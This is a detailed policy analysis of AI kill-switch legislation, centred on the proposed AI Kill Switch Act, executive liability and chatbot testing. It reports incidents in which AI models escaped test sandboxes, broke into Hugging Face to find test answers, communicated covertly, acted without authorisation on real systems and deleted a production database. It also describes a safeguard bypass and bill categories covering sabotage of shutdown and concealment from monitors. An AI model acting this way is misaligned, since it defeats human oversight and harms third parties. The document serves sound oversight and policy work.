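# Turning AI governance principles into law: kill switches, criminal liability for executives and drug-style testing of chatbots

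## What do the three proposals ask for, and what makes a principle enforceable?

AI governance means the laws, technical standards and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it has so far consisted of principles, which are statements by governments, companies or campaign groups about what AI developers ought to do. Principles are easy to sign because they bind nobody. Turning one into a binding statute requires much more detail, because a judge has to be able to tell who broke the law and how.

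The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 lists 33 AI governance principles, three of which would have strong effects if they became law. Under these three, powerful AI systems should have an off-switch, executives should face criminal penalties for certain harms, and chatbots should be tested before release "like drugs".

### The declaration and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technology, organised the declaration. In 2023, FLI published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the newspaper Dawn. The declaration came out of a series of workshops, and the coalition met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify it, according to FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*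 (Hardin, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute's web page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Organisations can apply to sign through a web form, and those listed include a record label and a travel site.

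Signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) indicates only general support. In the PDF edition from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and only FLI puts its name to the preamble. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, attached a statement that also supports "the spirit". Another signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote that some provisions on liability would need elaboration before they could become policy. No signatory has endorsed a specific kill-switch statute or criminal offence.

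The off-switch principle is a single sentence, under which "powerful AI systems must have mechanisms" that enable "human operators" to "promptly shut them down". Under the heading "Personal Liability", the signatories ask that executives face "criminal penalties" if they are "responsible for prohibited child-targeted systems" or for systems that cause "catastrophic harm". Under the testing principle, chatbots, like drugs, "must undergo pre-deployment testing" for "increased suicidal ideation", worsening mental illness, "escalation of acute crisis situations" and "other known harms".

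Each of these has a gap that would make it hard to enforce. A chatbot company could run every test on the list, get terrible results and still release the product without violating the text, because the text sets no pass mark and gives no authority the power to refuse. The phrase "prohibited child-targeted systems" depends on some other law to prohibit those systems. And "responsible" could describe the executive who ordered a dangerous release, or one who ran the department but didn't know about the release.

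### The poll

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), published alongside the declaration, reports an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026 with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. In the survey, 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, 77% wanted criminal penalties for the executives described above, and 74% wanted chatbots tested before release. Outright opposition was 3% for the off-switch, 12% for criminal penalties and 10% for testing. FLI did not name a polling company.

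The order and wording of the questions in FLI's questionnaire, released as *AI Principles* (2026), are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. Before rating any principle, respondents worked through six pairs of opposing statements, and the pro-regulation statements included arguments for the proposals. One contained the line "Powerful AI should have a dependable off-switch", and another included a call for testing chatbots for known risks. The rating questions then came under headings such as "Keeping Humans in Charge". People also tend to agree with survey statements, and none of the three rating questions mentioned a downside, such as a delayed product or a shutdown that also disables a hospital's software. The 83% for an off-switch should be compared with a high baseline, since even one of the least popular principles, that decisions about AI's role in society should require democratic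 support, got 66%.

The paired questions are better evidence because their opposing statements included drawbacks. About 72% preferred holding AI builders responsible for harm, while 15% chose the statement that harsh penalties would make teams "afraid to ship". On the broadest pair, 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's chose strong oversight over fast, lightly regulated development.

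Figures like these depend heavily on the question asked. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, had put support for regulating AI at 95% in both parties when he opened the New Orleans meeting a month earlier, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*. In a separate YouGov survey (2026) from the week before FLI's, 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, which at least supports the general mood. Most voters probably like all three ideas, but FLI did not ask them about a statute, or whether they would rather see an executive sued than jailed.

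### The parts of a statutory duty

Political scientists use Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's institutional grammar to break rules into parts. Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation*, used it to identify the sentences in EU law that regulate someone. A full rule has five parts: an actor, a word such as "must", an action, the circumstances, and an "or else". In their example, citizens must sort their recycling before throwing out the rubbish, or else be fined. In *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for encoding rules in this grammar, the actor is required but the "or else" is optional, and a drafter can write it as a separate, linked rule.

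The off-switch principle does not meet that test. It has a "must" and an action, but it places the duty on a machine. No court can fine a machine, and the declaration's principle against legal personhood for AI rules out holding one legally liable.

The EU's AI Act uses the same construction, but it works there because other articles put the burden on companies. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives "High-risk AI systems shall comply with the requirements established in this section" as one example of an obligation. The rule for importers, for instance, specifies the actor, the circumstances and the forbidden act: an importer with sufficient reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules may not put it on the market until someone has fixed it.

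To enforce a principle, a court needs a statute that, among other things, identifies the covered entity, the person or company that owes the duty. The statute must also describe the required conduct precisely enough for the entity to know when it has complied, and specify the trigger, the event or date that starts the duty. Criminal offences, and many civil ones, also need a mental element (mens rea), the state of mind that the accuser must prove. This may be intent, knowledge, recklessness (seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway) or negligence (missing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen). Under strict liability, the accuser has to prove only that the defendant did what the law forbids, not their state of mind.

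Campaign documents usually go no further than this. A working statute also specifies which records, tests or audits a company must produce to prove compliance, and who gets to see them. It sets a penalty and names an enforcer, perhaps a federal agency, a state attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) or injured people with a right to sue. Civil penalties usually mean money, and in the United States the accuser generally has to show only that a breach is more likely than not. Criminal penalties can mean prison, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Finally, the statute gives a company a way to challenge an order or a fine in court.

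### The off-switch sentence, word by word

With those parts in hand, the one-sentence principle turns into a long list of decisions for whoever has to draft the law.

| Words in the principle | What the drafter must decide |
|---|---|
| "Powerful" | Is the measure computing power, training cost, the developer's revenue or tested abilities? Who updates the threshold as technology moves? |
| "AI systems" | Does the duty attach to the trained model, to each product built on it, or to every running copy? Does it reach models that a company uses only internally? |
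| "must have" | Who owes the duty: the developer, the cloud provider that runs the model, or the business that deploys it? Does it begin at training or at release? |
| "mechanisms" | Will a software command do, or must there be a way to cut the power? How often must the company test it, and who checks the results? |
| "human operators" | Are these the developer's engineers, the customer's staff or a government official? Who has authority at three in the morning? |
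| "promptly" | Seconds, hours or days? Does the clock start at the first sign of trouble or at an official order? |
| "shut them down" | Must every copy stop, or only public access? Who may restart the system, and on what evidence? |
| (no words on this) | When must someone use the switch? What state of mind makes a failure punishable? Who enforces the duty, with what penalty, and can the company go to court before the shutdown or only afterwards? |

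The last row shows the largest omission. As worded, the principle requires having a switch but not using it. Statutes on kill switches, or shutdown capability, usually require both keeping the technical and organisational means to stop a system and using them when ordered.

Legislation usually replaces "powerful" with "frontier". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers define the category by computing power, cost or the developer's revenue because those are easier to check than ability. The row on copies is harder to put into law because anyone who has a copy of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and they cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Lawmakers who want every copy to stop must therefore either exempt these open-weight models or in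 effect forbid their release.

Vagueness can be useful, though. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that lawmakers should begin by writing high-level principles for frontier AI into law, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Specific rules give companies certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while principles can adapt as the technology changes. The chapter makes its recommendation on the condition that regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that governments urgently build the expertise to do so. It also assumes that safety practices are still immature and that developers know best how to improve them, so anyone who doubts those assumptions has reason to want more rules.

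The three proposals need different degrees of precision. For kill switches, a regulator who can inspect a company and argue with its engineers could work with "promptly" for a few years. For executive liability, a criminal court could do little with "responsible for", since a person facing prison has a strong claim to know beforehand what conduct is criminal. Testing falls in between, because a general duty to test is workable only if somebody has the authority to call a particular test inadequate.

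### Acting before, during and after harm

The proposals also differ in when the law applies. Chatbot testing applies before any harm occurs. Drug regulation is a strict version of this because it requires pre-market approval, which means a company may not sell a drug until an authority has judged the evidence of its safety. A duty to test is weaker unless a bad result blocks the sale. Both rely on predictions, and wrong predictions let harmful products through and keep useful ones out.

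A shutdown power is meant for use when an AI system is causing harm or appears about to. The company has to build the switch in advance, but the power works only if someone notices the problem in time. For this reason, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives pairs the power with incident reports, and it would let regulators slow or restrict a system before stopping it, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Drug law has a slower counterpart in post-market surveillance, the collection of evidence of harm after a product is on sale.

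Criminal liability mostly applies after harm has occurred. The court can then examine an actual event instead of predicting one, but the victims have already suffered and the prosecutor has to connect the harm to a particular executive. The threat of prison is meant to change decisions years earlier. Civil liability has the same timing but a lower burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a civil liability proposal, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A criminal law can apply earlier, depending on how it defines the offence. If the offence is releasing a child-targeted system that the law prohibits, a prosecutor may not need to wait until a child is injured, whereas an offence of causing catastrophic harm can be prosecuted only after that harm occurs.

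### From principle to law

Between a principle and a law there are several kinds of document, and news reports often call all of them "bills".

A model bill is a draft law that an outside group writes in the hope that a legislator will adopt it. It has no legal force. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, offered its *Model Legislation* (2025) for congressional offices to use in whole or in part. FLI has turned its testing principle into the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), with a blank where the state's name goes. On 4 December 2026 it added the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which proposes independent testing of dangerous AI systems before anyone uses or deploys them.

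Legislators write a discussion draft and publish it for comment before formally introducing a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released one for a federal AI framework in June 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). It would have barred states from requiring tests of AI models before release but let them regulate how people use the models. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law. This matters to anyone writing model bills for states because a single federal provision can override those bills.

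An introduced bill has a sponsor, a number and a committee. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly, where both called for stronger oversight of AI (Stan, *Hit the brakes*, 2026). Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which concerns another of the declaration's principles (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, 2026).

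One chatbot proposal seems to have moved from a model bill to a federal one. Advocacy groups published the model bill, Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), in January 2026. By July, Representative Valerie Foushee had a federal text with almost the same name, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), though the space for its bill number was still blank. The federal text opens with data privacy, and its prohibitions apply to a covered entity, the "artificial intelligence chatbot provider".

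To become law, a federal bill must pass the House and the Senate in identical words, and then the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Even once the bill is law, Congress may have left an agency to define a word such as "promptly", and the agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments before it can set a limit in hours.

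## What would a kill-switch law require?

Since publishing the declaration, FLI has backed a specific bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), includes endorsements from FLI's Hamza Chaudhry and several other advocacy groups.

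The bill is a long way from becoming law. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no votes. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress. Otherwise, the bill lapses in early January 2027 and he would have to reintroduce it. He would have more influence by then, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post.

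### What companies would have to build and report

The text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would add a single section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Most of its duties begin with a rule and not with the president's signature. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), must require covered entities to maintain the technical ability to:

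- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what the last ability adds to the first. It also does not mention training.

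Lieu has promoted the bill as a graduated system. In an August opinion piece, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), he summed up the design as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill's wording is weaker, because it puts the milder measures on a separate list that the Secretary only has to consider when writing the rule. These measures include slowing a system's output, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary could consider all this, require only the four blunt abilities, and still comply with the statute. A company ordered to slow a model's output might then have no means of doing so.

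The rule must also require companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. These reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Secretary would report to Congress only after an emergency order, so the public might never hear about incidents that led to no order.

The bill does not require companies to test their kill switches. CISA would have to publish shutdown standards within 180 days, but these are voluntary and arrive 90 days after the binding rule is due. Another clause could let companies escape the main duty. If a "technical defect" causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery, the law treats the violation as if it had never happened. The drafters presumably had small slips in mind, but a kill switch that fails in an emergency also has a technical defect. On a literal reading, a company could discover the fault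 that day, take four weeks to repair it and face no penalty. Requiring regular drills would help, as would limiting the 30-day period to defects that a company finds before anyone needs the switch.

### The emergency order

The Secretary's power to order a shutdown does not depend on the rule. The Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom can veto the decision. The Secretary may then, without a judge's prior approval, order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown.

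After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the record of what the system did. It must also notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. CISA must then verify that it did, through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model and makes the shutdown reversible.

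The bill changes the declaration's "promptly" to "as soon as practicable", but the phrase applies only to preserving, notifying and confirming. The bill sets no deadline for the stop itself, so the order would have to include one. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for restarting a system. A company whose model the government has switched off would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to let it restart the model, without knowing what evidence would be enough.

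If the Secretary issues an order at noon on 1 March, the company has until noon on 3 March to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the company files at the last minute, the Secretary has until 8 March to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company has until 30 April to seek review in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. It apparently doesn't have to wait for the Secretary's answer before doing so, and nothing in the bill stops the judges from pausing the order while they consider the case. Companies would still object on due process grounds that the hearing comes after the loss, and the courts would have to settle that question.

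### What defiance would cost

A company that breaches the Act's ordinary duties could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that violates the emergency provisions could owe up to $20 million a day. The Secretary can impose either fine only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider the company's culpability, its record and any good-faith efforts to comply.

These fines are small for the companies involved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. That is about $185 million a day. The maximum fine for defying an order is about 11% of daily revenue, and the ordinary maximum is about 1%. If a model brought in half of the company's revenue, shutting it down would cost about $92 million a day, while ignoring the order would cost at most $20 million.

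A large company probably wouldn't make that calculation openly. The Secretary can also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", and a company that defied the resulting court order would be in contempt. Customers and investors would also react. So the fines matter less for open defiance than for slow or partial compliance, where a company can plausibly argue it is doing its best. A fine set as a share of the system's revenue would rise with the company's incentive not to comply.

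### Which companies and which models?

A covered technology is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A company is a covered entity if it operates a covered technology or a system that incorporates one, offers that technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

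The revenue condition would probably not exempt an established developer's new models, even though a newly released model has no revenue from the previous year. The condition determines which companies are covered, and a covered company's switch has to work on "a covered technology of such covered entity", whether or not that model has earned anything. Coverage at launch matters because that is when people know least about how a model behaves.

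The Act would leave a gap that benefits newcomers. A company could release its first very capable model in January 2027, earn billions of dollars from it and have no duties under the Act until January 2028. A laboratory that sells nothing would never be covered. A company could also argue for the narrower reading, under which each model has to qualify separately. Broadband Breakfast describes covered systems as those that companies offer to third parties, which would leave out internal models.

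Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains a threshold that avoids most of this, although the company proposed it for testing and security duties, not for a kill switch. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that either earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory even before its first sale.

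The $100 million computing test is a bigger problem. An operation here is a single arithmetic step, and the cost of a training run is

cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A chip that does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, takes 2.5×10^11 seconds to do 10^26 operations. That is about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips such as Nvidia's B200 do more than twice as much work per second but cost more to rent. The prices below are assumptions that show how much the total cost could vary.

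| Useful operations per chip per second | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^14 (H100) | $2 | $139 million | 7.2×10^25 |
| 4×10^14 (H100) | $3 | $208 million | 4.8×10^25 |
| 9×10^14 (B200) | $4 | $123 million | 8.1×10^25 |
| 9×10^14 (B200) | $3 | $93 million | 1.1×10^26 |

Some leading models fall below this line. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, many had used "considerably less", and the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from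 rewards. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

A model trained with 9×10^25 operations could be covered or exempt, depending on the rental price the Secretary picks. One trained with 3×10^25 would cost about $42 million at the price in the table's first line and would be exempt at any of these prices. Only revenue from a covered technology counts towards the $500 million, so a company could have many billions in sales and still not be a covered entity if its best-selling products were cheap to train and its expensive model was too new to have earned that much.

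The bill does not settle whether "developed" covers only the final training run or also failed runs, experiments and the computing used to generate training data. Under the broader reading, far more models would pass $100 million. A fixed sum also becomes more lenient every year, because computing gets cheaper and developers learn to get the same ability from less of it. To address this, the bill would have the Secretary update both definitions within 90 days and then annually, taking into account what the systems can do and how companies distribute their weights. This gives the Secretary a lot of discretion, but given Kaplan's disclosure, the update requirement may be the most valuable part of the coverage provisions.

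### Does imminent danger count?

An order requires a determination that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
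- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could not act on imminent danger without a covered incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require no injury, so the Secretary could act on a warning sign, such as a system evading its monitor, before anyone was hurt. But if tests showed that a released model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the Secretary could not act on that finding alone, because it would not be a covered incident. The bill mentions "credible risk" only in describing the graduated capabilities that the Secretary might require companies to have.

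Some supporters described a broader power than the bill's trigger would allow. In the sponsors' announcement, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Lieu's opinion piece refers to a model that "poses a catastrophic risk".

The sponsors also cited a case from June 2026, which doesn't fit the bill well either. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let people use it to find and exploit security flaws. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone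 until the department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu argues, with some justification, that Washington had improvised a shutdown with a trade law that offered no intermediate steps. But the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised an order either, because the bypass was still only a risk. Nobody had died, and the model had not clearly pursued a goal of its own.

In other places the definition is too wide. The bill sets no minimum level of harm for a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include behaving contrary to instructions in any "high-stakes context". Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026. That incident might qualify, as might many smaller mishaps with coding agents. Each qualifying incident would require a report within 15 days and would allow the Secretary to issue an order against the whole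 model, limited only by the word "proportionate". It would make more sense to require serious actual or threatened harm in every category, and to let the Secretary act when such harm is imminent.

### The July 2026 escape

The sponsors' main example was an incident at OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack computer systems with some of its usual safeguards switched off. As OpenAI (2026) reported that July, the models got out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the open internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. An internal research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's existing models, also took part.

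An incident of any of the four kinds is covered only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because testers who provoke bad behaviour shouldn't expose their employer to a shutdown order. But in this case the test itself caused the harm.

The drafters could not have been responding to the escape. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models' involvement on 21 July. Two days later, the sponsors added the incident to their announcement but left the exclusion in the bill.

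OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered entity. The prototype could count as one of its covered technologies if its development cost more than $100 million, although OpenAI could argue for the narrower reading. The dispute would then be about whether the break-in happened outside structured testing. The government could point to the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires "a controlled environment", and argue that the test ended when the models reached other people's computers. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such requirement, and that the models were still working on the test. Both arguments are reasonable, which is a weakness in the bill because its sponsors used this event to promote it. Limiting the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test environment would remove the doubt.

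The government could instead rely on earlier conduct. OpenAI later disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the conduct began in May, during training runs, when agents found unauthorised ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet. The exclusion for testing would not obviously cover training. An internal team noticed some of the agents' conduct in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's, the 15-day report would have been due by about mid-June, a month before the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the 15 days started only with the security alert of 19 July, the report would have been due on 3 August, well after OpenAI had begun stopping the test runs and had told the public.

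An emergency order would have added little by then. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. The useful provisions would have been the duties to report early and preserve evidence, and CISA's power to check OpenAI's account of what it had shut down.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found that the models had reasoned in a biased way about evidence that their environment was real, and had acted recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal their actions.

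In Anthropic's case, the testing exclusion would raise the same dispute as in OpenAI's. The government would also struggle to show a loss of control, because the bill defines it by the system's goal and Anthropic's models kept working on the exercises they had been given. The problem was the methods they used, and their instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. OpenAI's incident fits the definition better, since some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. A drafter who wanted to cover both incidents would include unauthorised actions in the definition as well as unintended goals.

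The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident that August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The test was structured but not sealed, so the bill's exclusion might protect the riskier set-up.

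### Other ways to write the duty

California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers to build the capability for a "full shutdown" before they started training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and all copies and derivatives under the developer's control, but not open-weight copies held by others. Developers would also have had to describe in a written protocol when they would use the switch, and large computing providers would have needed the ability to cut off a customer's resources.

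California's SB 1047 had no revenue test and did not depend on release, so it could have applied to an internal prototype like OpenAI's. Its weakness was the size threshold. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's figures strengthen that objection. The bill also gave no official the power to order an immediate stop, though the state's attorney general could have gone to court.

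Some news reports used the phrase "kill switch" for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to define the levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The commitments do not require a mechanism for stopping a model that is already running. Each company sets its own thresholds and faces no penalty for ignoring them. The commitments are better than Lieu and Moran's bill on timing, though, because a company is supposed to act on the risk before an incident.

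In Britain, MPs have proposed an amendment aimed at shutting down data centres. Data-centre operators are an attractive place to put the duty because they can cut the power without the developer's cooperation and without deciding which company's model is at fault. The main objection is that a data centre may also run payroll systems, hospital records and other companies' models, which would lose power too. A legal power to shut down data centres therefore works best as a backup to a duty on the developer, for cases in which the developer cannot or will not act.

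Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The customer's staff, who are closest to the problem, can then use the switch, but it stops only the system they oversee. The Act's original timetable applied the rule from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

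For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also demand measures to reduce the risk if its evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern", even if no incident has occurred. The providers' duties have applied since August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion, and the American bill's maximum fine would reach that amount after 102 days.

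## Would a shutdown order work in practice?

Fining a company for ignoring a shutdown order makes sense only if the company can obey it, and that depends on where the model is running. A company runs a model by loading its weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually in a data centre, along with software that receives requests and returns answers. A popular model runs as many identical copies at several sites, so no single switch can turn it off. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the company would have to disable or slow several technical processes, and that the government would depend on its cooperation.

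### Copies that somebody manages

Copies of a model on the developer's own servers are the easiest to stop. Anthropic received the export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. The same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it announced that it was removing both models for every customer and leaving its other models running. So a developer can withdraw one product from a very large number of users at short notice.

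Agents are models that carry out tasks on other computers with little supervision. Blocking customers' access doesn't necessarily stop an agent halfway through a job, so the company must also stop the copy of the model that is directing it. The agent then can't choose its next step, but any program it has already started on someone else's computer keeps running.

Some of the roughly 200 organisations that Anthropic had chosen to try Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, kept their access after the June shutdown, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The directive covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but apparently not the preview. An order that identifies a model only by its product name can leave much of the dangerous ability in use, even if the company complies fully.

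Many businesses reach a model through a cloud provider instead. AWS's *Data protection*, in the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock service, says that Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that Amazon staff own and operate, and that the developer has no access to them. A developer ordered to shut down those copies would therefore have to ask Amazon to do it. Such requests evidently worked in June, because Anthropic later had to restore access on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds separately, after restoring its own services.

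The AI Kill Switch Act might let the Secretary of Homeland Security order Amazon directly to shut down Claude, because Amazon operates the model, offers it as a hosted service and could well earn $500 million a year from it. But the U.S. House text requires a company to have a switch only for its own covered technology, and Amazon could argue that Claude belongs to Anthropic. Letting one order bind every company that hosts the model would avoid that argument.

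A shutdown order is harder to carry out when a customer runs the model on machines that the customer controls, sometimes on a network with no connection to the internet. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A developer ordered to shut down such a model could only ask the customer to stop using it.

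The bill requires a covered company to keep the ability to stop its models and makes no exception for private deployments. Read literally, it would force developers either to build a remote cut-off into privately deployed copies or to stop selling them. One option is a licence that expires every few days unless the developer renews it, though somebody would have to carry each renewal by hand to an isolated network. A military customer would have good reason to refuse, since a late renewal could stop the system during an operation. It would be simpler to make whoever operates the copy responsible for shutting it down, and to require the developer to keep a list of such customers and a 24-hour telephone number.

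### Copies that nobody can recall

If a government ordered the developer of an open-weight model to shut it down, the developer could close its hosted service and take down its download page. But copies on other people's machines would keep working, and those people could share them.

The bill contains no exemption for open-weight models, so Lieu's statement in August that the bill as written would not affect them is slightly too broad (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A developer that publishes its weights and also sells hosted access could be a covered entity if it earned enough from the model, but a shutdown order would reach only the hosted service.

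How much this limits a shutdown depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for the best open models between January and May 2026.

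The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, and six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These groups used different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap has narrowed since the summer.

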